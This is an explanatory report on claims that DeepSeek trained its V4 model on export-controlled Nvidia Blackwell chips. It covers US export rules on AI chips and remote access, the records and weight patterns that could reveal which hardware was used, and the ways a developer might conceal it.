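# Hiding the use of restricted chips in AI training: motives, traces and means of detection

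## The accusation against DeepSeek and the background to it

On 23 February 2026, Reuters reported that DeepSeek, an AI developer in Hangzhou, China, had trained its newest model on Blackwell chips, then Nvidia's most advanced AI chips. US export controls bar Blackwell shipments to China. Reuters's source, an unnamed senior official in the Trump administration, also predicted that DeepSeek would remove the "technical indicators" that might reveal its use of American chips. A developer that trains a model on restricted hardware can leave evidence in places such as its own files, its suppliers' records and possibly the published model itself, and it may have reasons to hide that evidence.

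### The claim and the replies

In The Telegraph India's version of the dispatch, the official said the chips were probably clustered at DeepSeek's data centre in Inner Mongolia, an autonomous region of China. The official thought the model probably also relied on distillation, which means training a new model with the help of an older and stronger one.

Two days after the first report, Reuters' *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia, sources say* (2026) added that, according to the official, DeepSeek planned to claim publicly that it had trained the model on chips from Huawei, a Chinese company that makes its own AI chips. The second report was also worded less certainly about the indicators, saying that DeepSeek "may seek to" remove them, whereas the first said the US government believed that DeepSeek "will" do so.

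The official declined to say how the US government had obtained the information or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips, and published no evidence. Neither dispatch defines "technical indicators", which could mean log files, software settings or patterns in the model itself. The prediction is also hard to test. If outsiders find no indicators, DeepSeek may have removed them, or it may never have used the chips. Only finding an indicator would favour one explanation over the other. In November 2026, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, a study by the researcher Will DePue, reported one in the published weights of six Chinese models, two of them from DeepSeek.

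Nobody with direct knowledge confirmed or denied the account. Nvidia declined to comment, and neither DeepSeek nor the US Commerce Department, which oversees the export controls, responded. The Chinese embassy in Washington objected in general terms to "overstretching the concept of national security" and to the "expansive use of export controls". At the Chinese foreign ministry's press conference on 24 February, a Reuters reporter asked whether the account was accurate and whether Chinese firms could use Blackwell chips without violating the controls. Spokesperson Mao Ning replied, "I'm not familiar with what you mentioned," according to the official transcript (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on February 24, 2026*, 2026). Mao then referred to China's known position on US chip exports and did not answer the question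 about lawful use. These replies are weak evidence for or against the account, since companies and ministries often decline to discuss such reports whether or not they are true.

The technology news site The Information had already reported in December 2025, citing unnamed sources, that DeepSeek was using smuggled Blackwell chips to develop its next model. According to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), the alleged route ran through data centres in countries that permit the sale of the chips. After companies that develop server equipment had inspected the installations there, smugglers reportedly dismantled the machines and shipped them to China. Tom's Hardware, citing the same story, added that the smugglers preferred servers with eight B200 chips, a Blackwell type, to the much larger GB200 NVL72 system because the smaller machines are easier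 to move covertly. Nvidia answered that it had seen no substantiation of such "phantom" data centres and had received no tips about them. As quoted by Gizmodo, it called the smuggling "far-fetched", but it said that it pursued every tip. Nvidia's lack of evidence does not settle whether the smuggling happened.

Reuters treated its official's words as the US government's confirmation of The Information's story. That may be right, but the official would not say how the government knew, so an outsider cannot tell whether the two accounts are independent or come from the same source. An earlier version of the Reuters dispatch, published by The Straits Times as *China’s DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, described the news as "not previously reported", while the later version credits The Information.

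Reports from the following summer connect DeepSeek with Inner Mongolia but do not confirm the official's claim. Oladimeji (2026), in *DeepSeek Plans 1GW Data Center in Inner Mongolia, China*, relayed a Bloomberg report that DeepSeek wanted a very large data centre in Ulanqab to be partly operating by the end of 2027 or early 2028. In August DeepSeek advertised for data-centre engineers in Ulanqab, among other places, according to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek, Other Chinese Tech Firms Show Signs of Expanding Into AI Infrastructure*. A model that was nearly ready in February 2026 cannot have been trained at a site that opens in 2027. If the official was right, the Blackwell chips were in an earlier building, owned or rented, and neither the plan nor the job notices are evidence for or against that.

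### Chips, training runs and weights

A large language model, such as those DeepSeek makes, is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input to produce an output. Before training, a program fills the list with pseudorandom starting values, a step called initialisation. Training then repeats the same cycle many times. The model receives a batch of text and predicts, at each point, the next token (a word or a piece of one). The program measures how far the predictions missed, works out which small change to each weight would have reduced the error, and makes those changes. At intervals it saves a copy of all the weights, called a checkpoint, so that a crash does not erase the whole run. The developer eventually releases one of the last checkpoints. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights for anyone to download, but developers normally keep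 their logs and intermediate checkpoints private.

Almost all the work in this cycle is multiplying and adding large tables of numbers, and most of these operations can be done at the same time. AI chips, also called GPUs, therefore each contain many processing units that work in parallel. Nvidia calls these units streaming multiprocessors (SMs).

Even so, one chip is far too slow. A common rule of thumb, which Unemployment Labs also uses, puts the computation in a training run at

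operations ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of weights that the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The factor of six arises because each weight takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes its prediction, and in about four more when the program works out the corrections. Suppose, with round numbers chosen for illustration, that N is 40 billion and D is 15 trillion. The run then needs 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations. A chip with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second that achieves 35 per cent of that peak, the share that Unemployment Labs assumes, would take about 326 years. Two thousand such chips, if they share the work well, take about sixty days.

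Actual training runs are roughly this size. DeepSeek-V3, which came out in December 2024, used 2,000 to 2,500 chips by the study's calculation, and DeepSeek disclosed 2,048. The model the official spoke of came out in April 2026 as V4, in two versions. The study's best estimate is 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwell chips over two to three months for V4-Pro and 1,000 to 1,500 over six to eight weeks for V4-Flash. The uncertainty is large (750 to 6,000 chips for V4-Pro), and the estimates assume that the weights were initialised and trained on the same type of chip. At about $70,000 per chip, a price the study infers from a press report on a Malaysian installation, the best estimate for V4-Pro implies hardware worth $140 million to $175 million. Such a cluster needs sellers, carriers, a building and a lot of electricity, so people outside the developer learn something about it.

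Hopper and Blackwell are successive generations of Nvidia's data-centre chips. The H100, H200 and H800 belong to Hopper, the older generation, and the B200, B300, GB200 and GB300 belong to Blackwell. DeepSeek used H800s for R1, the model that made it widely known in early 2025, and Nvidia's staff helped it get more out of them, according to a congressman's letter described in Bloomberg's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026). Developers want Blackwell chips because they are faster, but the difference that matters for detection is the number of SMs, which Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* gives as 132 for Hopper, 148 for the B200 and B300, and 152 for the GB200 and GB300. The SM count affects how a chip divides up the work of initialising a model's weights, so it can leave a pattern in them. The three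 Hopper chips share one pattern, so finding it doesn't show which of them the developer used.

Export rules also differ between the chip generations. President Trump decided in December 2025 to let Chinese firms buy the H200, although shipments had stalled when Reuters published its report in February. In November 2026, Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise* described the H200 as legal to ship to China and Blackwell as still banned.

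Training is also distinct from inference, the running of a finished model to answer users, and the two can happen on different hardware. This distinction matters for the predicted claim about Huawei. Developers usually share a new model with the big chipmakers before release so that the chipmakers' software runs it efficiently. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that DeepSeek gave Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers a head start of several weeks with V4, but gave Nvidia and its US competitor AMD no early access. Reuters could not determine why. Such preparation makes a finished model run well on Huawei's chips, whatever hardware it was trained on. In November 2026, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) still described full training on Huawei chips as a plan for DeepSeek's next model, which would extend a partnership that had so far concerned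 inference.

### Three questions behind the word "banned"

Headlines about the case describe the chips as "banned". That word conflates three questions: which chip the developer used, where the chip was located and who supplied it, and whether the use was unlawful. The official was firm about the chip, hedged on its location ("likely"), and declined to discuss the supplier. Reuters wrote only that the training "could represent a violation".

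These gradations disappeared within a day. On 24 February Representative Bill Huizenga opened a House hearing on export enforcement by saying that Reuters had reported training on "illegally smuggled" chips (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *South and Central Asia Subcommittee Chairman Bill Huizenga Delivers Opening Remarks*, 2026). Saif Khan, a former White House official whom Reuters had quoted in its own story, likewise spoke of "smuggled Blackwells". A letter from Senator Cotton's office stayed closer to the original by attributing the claim to "a U.S. official", though it placed the claim in a list of items about chip smuggling. If Blackwell chips are in Inner Mongolia, somebody probably broke a rule to get them there, since nobody may ship them to China. But that inference depends entirely on the location, and the only public evidence for the location is one unnamed person's statement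 that the chips are "likely" there.

The same confusion can also help the accused. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a congressional panel that the United States was not selling Blackwell chips to China, according to Washington Examiner's *Lutnick says US isn’t sending China ‘best chips’ despite Chinese demand*. That could be true even if a Chinese developer were training on Blackwell chips, because the developer could get them through a reseller or use them remotely.

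Tencent, one of China's largest internet companies, is an example of the network route. The Financial Times, as quoted by Wccftech, reported that Tencent had gained access through a third party to a significant portion of the 15,000 Blackwell processors of Datasection, a cloud provider in Tokyo. Datasection's contracts with this customer came to more than $1.2 billion. The chips, B200s and B300s, are mainly in Japan and Australia. According to Asianet Newsable, Datasection's chief executive, Norihiko Ishihara, would neither confirm nor deny that Tencent was the customer. The Financial Times called the arrangement "legal but geopolitically fraught". The OECD's *Tencent Circumvents US Export Controls to Access Nvidia Blackwell AI Chips* (2025), an AI incident database entry whose summary is AI-generated, also treats it as lawful under the rules of December 2025.

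Suppose Tencent had trained a model on B200s in Japan and published the weights, and a second developer had done the same on B200 servers smuggled into China in the way The Information described. A checker who could identify the type of chip from the weights would get the same answer for both models. But the first developer would have rented a machine from a Japanese company under rules that allowed it, while the second would have used one exported to China illegally. The checker would need a lease, a shipping record or a witness to distinguish the two cases. Unemployment Labs acknowledges this limit, saying that its own results do not establish where the chips were, how the developers got access or whether anyone violated the controls. Even with the lease, the checker would need to know when the training took place, because the lawfulness of the rental depends on the rules in force at that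 time.

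## When the use of a chip is restricted

The US Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces, regulate exports of goods from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. They do not regulate training on a chip as such. A developer's use of a chip is restricted when a transaction behind that use needs a licence from BIS, whether the developer owns the chip or reaches it over a network. Restricted use is lawful if BIS granted the licence. If nobody obtained one, somebody broke the rules, but it may have been a seller or data-centre operator rather than the developer.

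Whether a transaction needs a licence depends on the chip's performance, its destination and the company that receives it. Since November 2026 it has also depended on who uses the data centre where the chip ends up. BIS has changed these tests several times since 2022, so whether a use was restricted depends on the rules in force at the time.

### The controls on hardware

BIS introduced its broad controls on AI chips for China in October 2022. They covered shipments from the United States and foreign-made goods produced with certain US technology, according to Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls To Limit The Development And Production* (2022). The inclusion of foreign-made goods matters because Nvidia has its chips made in Taiwan. A chip fell under the controls only if it exceeded limits on both processing performance and interconnect bandwidth, the speed at which it exchanges data with other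 chips. Nvidia designed the H800 for China to stay within the bandwidth limit, so it has the computing performance of an H100 but slower links.

A year later BIS removed the bandwidth test, as Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) explains. The change took effect on 17 November 2023 through BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Since then high performance alone has been enough. BIS measures it as total processing performance (TPP):

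TPP = 2 × R × b,

where R is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations (a multiplication and an addition together) in trillions per second, and b is the length in bits of the numbers it works on. For an H100 working on 8-bit numbers, R is about 990, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. The main limit is 4,800, according to Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023), and a lower limit applies to chips that pack much performance into a small area. The H800, with the same TPP as the H100, was more than three times over the main limit. An exporter now needed a licence to send one to China, and BIS reviewed such applications with a presumption of denial, meaning that it would normally refuse.

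The 2023 rule also introduced a headquarters test. It required a licence for chips going to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the company itself was located. The same applies to Macau and the other countries in the EAR's Country Group D:5, which are under US arms embargoes. "Chinese company" below means a company that meets this test. A Chinese company could therefore not avoid the controls by having a Malaysian subsidiary buy the chips. Some firms later doubted that the requirement was still in force, but on 31 May 2026 BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that it was.

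President Trump's December 2025 decision to open the Chinese market to the H200 became a regulation on 15 January 2026, in BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Exporters still need a licence, but BIS now decides case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Under the rule, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of the amount shipped to US customers for use in the United States, and the recipient must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) adds that an independent party must test the chips in the United States.

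The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, below the limit of 21,000, while the B200's is about 36,000. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) confirmed in November that BIS still presumes denial of licences for China for chips above the limit. The "ban" on Blackwell is therefore legally a requirement for a licence that BIS will normally refuse.

### Rented chips before November 2026

A developer that rents chips abroad receives the results of computation over a network, and the chips don't move. BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity in this way is not subject to the EAR, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned that the provider ships no "commodity, software, or technology to the user", as quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government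 Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

Chinese companies could thus apparently rent chips that they could not buy. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) links this to the rise of Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand among the largest importers of advanced AI chips, though it says some of those chips probably went on to China.

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and issued a policy statement on chips used to train models for Chinese parties. It warned that a supplier might need a licence if it knew that a cloud provider would train a model for such a party and that the model would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The statement did not restrict ordinary commercial training.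 BIS also advised exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts.

BIS has since interpreted its 2023 control much more broadly. The control applies to chips supplied "for an entity" with a Chinese headquarters or parent. In the preamble to its November 2026 rule, quoted in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS states that the control "is not, and has never been limited only to" chips delivered to such a company. BIS says it also covers chips that the company bought, directly or through others, and chips in a data centre where the company was the exclusive or primary remote user, with more than 50 per cent of the total compute. BIS advises companies that violated the requirement under this interpretation to report themselves.

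The part about purchases is plausible. If a Malaysian firm orders servers with a Chinese company's money and on its instructions, those servers can naturally be described as supplied "for" the Chinese company. The part about remote users is much weaker. The wording of the 2023 control did not mention rented computing, and BIS's published advice suggested that the control did not cover it. In the preamble to the 2023 rule, BIS raised the subject as a concern and asked the public for comments, which suggests that it did not think the control had settled the matter. Heim and Egan (2023) responded with *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* in December 2023, a month after the control took effect. BIS later supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it power over such access, but Congress has not passed it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues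 Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's assertions about earlier deployments "contestable".

BIS bases its reading on the wording of § 744.23(a)(3) of the EAR, but the AI Diffusion Rule had moved the requirement for the most powerful chips out of § 744.23(a) in January 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*. For chips shipped in 2025 and 2026, a court would therefore have to decide which wording applied before deciding what it meant.

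### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The new rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), became public on 16 November 2026 and took effect three days later. It is an interim final rule, so it already binds companies even though BIS is accepting comments until January 2027. It formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

Its central provision is a new § 744.24. Nobody may export, reexport or transfer an advanced AI chip without a licence if they know that it is destined for a data centre, anywhere outside the United States, that gives or will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips concerned. Sites that share work over a network count together, so an operator cannot stay below the limit by splitting a cluster between two buildings. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability,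 as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) points out. BIS did not convert the threshold into numbers of chips, but the National Law Review article did:

| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| GB200 NVL72 rack (72 chips) | 2,592,000 | 5 |
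| GB300 NVL72 rack (72 chips) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

Even the low end of Unemployment Labs' range for DeepSeek's V4-Pro, 750 Blackwell chips, is more than twice the threshold for B200s. But the threshold limits only how many chips a Chinese company can access at once, not how long it can use them. At 35 per cent of their 16-bit peak speed, 333 B200s would finish the example run of 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations in a little over five months. The computation that the study estimates for V4-Pro would take them one to two years. A developer willing to wait could therefore still train a fairly large model on rented Blackwell chips without anyone needing a licence under § 744.24.

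The rule binds the seller of the chips and anyone who holds them later. If an operator imports chips lawfully and later rents them to Chinese companies above the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within the country, for which the operator needs a licence. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), this applies even if the operator had no part in the original export and the chips never leave the building. Intermediaries don't remove the requirement. If a data centre rents to a Singaporean firm that trains a model for a Chinese company, the computing still counts as provided "for" the Chinese company. The developer at the end of the chain does not have to apply for the licence.

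Operators that already provided a "significant volume" of computing to Chinese companies before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Filing an application by then is not enough. BIS does not define "significant volume", and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer find it unclear how the deadline fits with the general prohibition. BIS decides on applications case by case. Computing that serves only commercial recommender systems, such as the ranking tools of online shops, is exempt if the supplier reports it.

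The rule works mainly through the supply of chips and places no general duty on cloud providers to register their customers. An exporter that wants to show that it did not know of a forbidden use has to obtain and keep records of the data centre's customer checks, including whether any customer is under direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If the data centre will not or cannot supply this information, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of a forbidden use unless the exporter resolves the doubt first. In practice, an operator that wants more chips has to be able to prove who its customers are. It also needs this information because it may have to apply for a licence itself.

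Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Recipients with a US headquarters or parent are exempt, provided the supplier files monthly reports.

Section 744.24 by its terms does not cover a Chinese developer that rents Blackwell chips in an American data centre, because those chips have not left the United States. The rule also may not survive in full. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the statutory authority for all of it, since BIS had itself sought a new law on remote access.

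### Five cases

If a Chinese developer bought H800s in the summer of 2023 and trained a model on them in 2025, almost certainly neither the developer nor the seller broke a rule. The chips were below the bandwidth limit when the seller shipped them, and the later change applied to new transactions, not to possession or continued use. A resale inside China after the change could need a licence, however. It is hard to prove which chips a developer used, because a checker with only the model's weights could not tell a developer with lawfully bought H800s from one with smuggled H100s.

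If smugglers bring Blackwell chips into China, whoever shipped them there without a licence has broken the rules. The original seller committed no violation if it sold the servers to a data centre in a country where no export licence was required and had no reason to suspect the buyer. Whether the developer broke the rules depends on what it knew, because one of the EAR's general prohibitions forbids anyone to buy, use or conceal a controlled item while knowing that a violation has occurred in connection with it. A developer that ordered the smuggled servers would clearly fall under this prohibition. One that bought them from a Chinese dealer could claim ignorance, but not very convincingly, since it is widely known that BIS does not normally license Blackwell exports to China.

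Suppose the developer rented 2,000 B200s in Malaysia in early 2026. If the operator was an independent company that had bought the chips for its own business, and the developer used less than half of the operator's capacity, nobody broke a rule even on BIS's wide reading, unless the parties knew of a military-intelligence or weapons purpose. Shipments to Malaysia needed no licence in practice, because BIS did not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. If the developer used more than half of the capacity, BIS would say that the exporter had needed a licence. A court could well disagree, given BIS's earlier advice and because the control's wording does not mention remote use. The exporter's breach is much more certain if the developer was the real buyer, and close to certain if the operator was a Chinese company. BIS's reading does not make renting in itself a violation by the developer in any of these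 cases.

In the reported arrangement between Tencent and the Japanese provider Datasection, it matters on BIS's reading of the old law whether Tencent's "significant portion" of Datasection's Blackwell chips was more than half.

After 19 November 2026, the same Malaysian rental requires a licence, because two thousand B200s come to 72 million TPP, six times the threshold. If a supplier ships the chips for this purpose, it needs a licence under § 744.24 and, unless the recipient is American, another because of the destination. If the chips are already in Malaysia, the operator needs a licence before it starts to rent them out. The text leaves little doubt that an operator that knowingly goes ahead without one breaks the rule, although no court has yet tested BIS's authority. For a rental that began before the rule, the position is uncertain until February 2027. The developer could also be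 liable if it hid its Chinese parent to get the contract, because the EAR forbids causing or aiding someone else's violation.

The last case is a model whose weights a developer initialised on rented Blackwell chips abroad and then trained on Hopper chips in China. Setting the initial weights takes very little computing compared with training and can be done on far fewer than 334 B200s. Such a rental would need no licence under § 744.24 even now. Moving the weights to China would not need one under the AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights either, since BIS never enforced that control and has now repealed it. Whether anyone broke a rule then depends on the Hopper chips. Nobody did if they were H800s from before the control or H200s that came with a licence. If they were smuggled H100s, there was a violation, but the Blackwell pattern in the weights would draw attention to the lawful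 part of the work. I am fairly certain of this reading for a small rental, but a large one raises the same questions as the Malaysian cases.

### What an investigator must prove beyond the chip type

An investigator who has established that a developer used a B200 still needs to know where the chip was at the time. If it was in China, the main remaining question is whether BIS had licensed the export. Individual licences are not normally public, so an outsider can seldom rule one out completely, but the presumption of denial for Blackwell chips such as the B200 makes one unlikely. A licence for an H200 is a realistic possibility, so the investigator has to check for one.

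If the chip was in another foreign country, the investigator needs the dates of the shipment and the rental, the identity of the buyer and the operator, and the headquarters of their ultimate parents. The developer's share of the data centre's capacity matters under the old law, as BIS reads it, while the new rule looks instead at the total TPP available to Chinese companies. A model's weights contain none of this information. To hold a seller, operator or developer responsible, the investigator will often also have to show what that party knew, for instance through contracts, messages or the customer checks that the seller received.

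DeepSeek's V4 came out in April 2026, so its original training took place before the remote-access rule existed. Even if DeepSeek trained it on Blackwell chips, a case for a violation would need evidence that the chips were in China, that a Chinese company had bought them or operated the data centre, or that DeepSeek had used most of a foreign data centre's capacity. The last of these would support a case only if BIS's disputed reading of the 2023 control held up.

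## What a training run records, and what it means to remove a trace

An investigator who wants to know which chip a developer used, where and when, depends on the traces the training run left. A large run leaves many, because engineers and accountants need records for payment, repairs and restarts after a crash. Hardly anyone creates these records to identify a chip, and many contain no information about which one was used.

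### From the order to the release

The earliest records are commercial. A developer that buys servers gets an invoice, which normally lists the product and quantity, and the seller, carrier and bank keep their own records. A developer that rents gets a contract and regular bills, often with the type of machine and the hours of use. Under export law, a rental contract can be more useful evidence than an invoice because it may identify the chip, place and dates in one document. But it may also be vague, for instance if a reseller charges a flat monthly price for "computing services".

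A program called a job scheduler assigns work to the machines in a cluster. DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a scheduler that may interrupt any task at any time, and adds that hardware failures are common in large clusters. The developer therefore has to save its progress continually. In the later stages of training, V4 generates text, and DeepSeek's system logs each new token immediately so that it can resume an interrupted text where it stopped. Another log holds every command that the model runs in its practice environments, with the results. These logs are enormous, but they mostly concern the model's output and probably contain little about the chips. The scheduler's list of machines and error messages from the chips' drivers are more useful to an investigator, because they identify the hardware for engineers who have to replace broken parts.

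Checkpoints serve a similar purpose. When V4's training became unstable, as it did at times, DeepSeek went back to an earlier saved state. Besides the weights, a checkpoint often includes metadata such as the date, the software version or the machine. Even casual notes can identify the hardware. For example, the owner of a small personal repository, *drift-sampler artifacts*, lists 34 checkpoint files from a workstation with an RTX 5090, an Nvidia consumer chip, and 30 from a set of runs on H200s. Large developers may well keep similar notes with their private checkpoints, but outsiders cannot see them.

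Training code usually reveals who made the chip. Code for Nvidia chips relies on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, whereas Huawei's Ascend chips have their own libraries. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) describes the main ones: CANN, which runs the calculations, and HCCL, which passes data between chips. Hopper is harder to tell from Blackwell, although compiler settings can help, because Nvidia's compiler has different target numbers for the two generations. Code also shows only which chips a developer prepared to use. The Chinese outlet 36Kr, translated in ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4*, linked V4's delay to moving DeepSeek's training framework from Nvidia to Ascend. A developer in that position has code for both, and ChinaTalk judged that V4 probably still relied on Nvidia chips.

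Electricity and network data show the scale and timing of a run but rarely which chip it used. A B200 draws up to about 1,000 watts and an H100 up to about 700, so 2,000 B200s draw about as much power as 2,900 H100s.

Finally, the developer publishes a technical report, some documentation and, if the model is open, the weights. The fact that a finished model can run on a chip is not evidence that the chip was used to train it, though it is easy to misread that way. For example, NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro* page lists the A100, H100, H200 and B200 as supported, and *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) reports running the smaller version on AMD's MI250.

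| Record | What a reader can learn about the chip | Who holds a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase orders, invoices, shipping papers | Usually the product and quantity, sometimes serial numbers | Buyer, seller, intermediaries, carriers, banks, customs authorities |
| Rental contracts and bills | Often the machine type, hours and dates, sometimes the location | Developer, data-centre operator, any reseller |
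| Support messages and repair claims | The product and its faults | Developer, chip or server maker |
| Scheduler, error and monitoring logs | Machine names, number of chips, running times, often the chip type | Developer, and possibly the operator if the machines are rented |
| Configuration files and training code | The chip's maker, sometimes its generation | Developer, and the public if the developer releases them |
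| Private checkpoints and their metadata | Sometimes the machine or software version | Developer, any outside storage provider |
| Power and network data | Rough scale and timing | Operator, electricity supplier, network carriers |
| Job advertisements | Required chip software, sites of data centres | Developer, recruitment sites, anyone who saved them |
| Technical report and documentation | Whatever the developer chooses to state, and occasional hints | The public |
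| Published weights | Possibly a pattern that depends on the type of chip | Everyone who downloaded them |

### Copies and traces outside the developer's control

A developer can erase only the copies of a record that it controls. *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military* (Nellis, 2026) reports that a House committee got documents about that help from Nvidia. DeepSeek could have deleted every message on its own servers without affecting those documents. The smuggling route that Bloomberg relayed in December 2025 would also have left records with the companies that reportedly inspected the servers abroad, though an inspection report would show only where the servers were on the day of the inspection.

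Published weights are even harder to recall. According to DeepSeek (2026), V4 is under the MIT License, which lets anyone copy and share the files. If DeepSeek replaced the files on its own page, other people would still have copies of the old ones.

A developer may also fail to remove a trace because it does not know the trace exists. The clearest candidates are the patterns that Unemployment Labs reported in the weights of V4 and four other Chinese models. Tom's Hardware described the technique as new in November 2026, about seven months after V4's release. Whether DeepSeek knew of the patterns in April is unknown.

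Job advertisements can reveal which chips a company uses, and a company can't easily avoid this because it has to tell applicants which skills it needs. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026), a study for the research organisation Epoch AI, covers advertisements from six Chinese AI companies. One ByteDance post required experience with CUDA and with TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's software for running language models, so Wu, Denain and Ho concluded that ByteDance still used Nvidia chips for inference. Another asked for knowledge of Ascend and Cambricon, two Chinese product lines. They also found a DeepSeek post for a data-centre job in Inner Mongolia. But the advertisements didn't identify the chips behind any particular large model, and they found nothing in them about foreign cloud computing.

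A technical report can contain hints about the training chips even when it doesn't name them. DeepSeek writes that one part of V4's attention mechanism multiplies numbers entirely in a 4-bit format. Blackwell chips have circuits for this, unlike Hopper chips. This is weak evidence that DeepSeek trained V4 on Blackwell chips, since software can imitate the format on other chips, and a developer may choose it to suit the chips on which customers will later run the model.

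### Five ways to conceal a chip

People use phrases like "removing traces" for at least five acts: silence, selective disclosure, false statement, alteration and deletion. These acts affect different records, and an outsider needs different evidence to detect each one.

Silence means publishing nothing about the chip. DeepSeek's documentation for V4 has no entry for training hardware, and its "Required hardware" line concerns only running the model. DeepSeek was more open about V3. Gregory Allen, a policy analyst, cited the V3 paper's figure of 2,788,000 GPU-hours on H800s in testimony to the House science committee, and Sherwood News' *The trillion dollar mystery surrounding DeepSeek's Nvidia GPUs* gives the size of the cluster as 2,048 chips. Together, these figures imply about 57 days of training. Silence leaves every existing record intact, and it counts as concealment only if the developer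 meant to hide the chip. A developer may also leave out the hardware to protect commercial information, or because nobody thought to include it.

A developer can also mislead with true statements by leaving out important facts. *DeepSeek-V4* describes the model's training in detail. V4-Pro uses 49 billion weights for each token and learned from 33 trillion tokens, in batches of up to 94.4 million. At roughly six operations per weight per token, that is about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations. But the description of the training set-up does not include the type of chip, the number of chips or the GPU-hours. Elsewhere DeepSeek mentions that it tested a method for overlapping computation and communication on both Nvidia and Huawei chips. A hasty reader could conclude that it trained V4 on both, but the speed gains it reports there are for running models, including text generation during later training.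 DeepSeek does not claim more than that, and nothing in the wording shows an intention to mislead.

Developers can disclose selectively more easily when a model was trained on more than one kind of chip. According to Financial Express, Unemployment Labs found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7-Code contained weights from the Hopper era and a small part that matched the B200 or B300. If that reading is right, a developer of such a model could truthfully name the Hopper chips and omit the others.

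A developer can go further and falsely name a chip that it did not use. The official predicted to Reuters that DeepSeek would credit Huawei's chips, which would be a false statement if the official was right about Blackwell. Some evidence suggests that false statements are rare. Unemployment Labs also examined 24 models whose developers had named their hardware, and the patterns in the weights matched the named hardware in every case. But these comparisons were also the test of the method itself, so they are not a fully independent test of the developers. Developers who volunteer the information are also the least likely to have something to hide. And because all Hopper chips share one pattern, the comparisons would not have revealed a developer that used H100s and claimed H800s.

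Alteration changes a record that already exists, such as a log, a checkpoint's metadata or an invoice. Falsifying shipping papers also counts as alteration, and so would changing a model's weights to obscure a hardware pattern. An altered record can mislead more than a press statement does, because people tend to trust documents produced in the course of ordinary work. Alteration is also riskier for the developer, because an edited invoice has to match the seller's copy, and an edited log has to be consistent with the bills, the number of chips and the training speed.

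Deletion destroys all or part of a record. It leaves a checker no false statement to refute, but it can leave a gap, for example if a developer has every log from a run except those that identify the machines. Removing a line about hardware from a draft report before publication is a borderline case, because someone at the company has deleted the line but the published report looks the same as one that never had it.

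### Routine loss

Many records are deleted for reasons other than hiding a chip. Companies set logs to expire after some weeks or months to save storage, and engineers delete old checkpoints for the same reason. Stored as 32-bit numbers, V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion weights would take up 6.4 terabytes, so a hundred intermediate checkpoints would need at least 640 terabytes. Careful developers also remove passwords, internal addresses and machine names from code before publishing it, for security, and this can remove information about the hardware.

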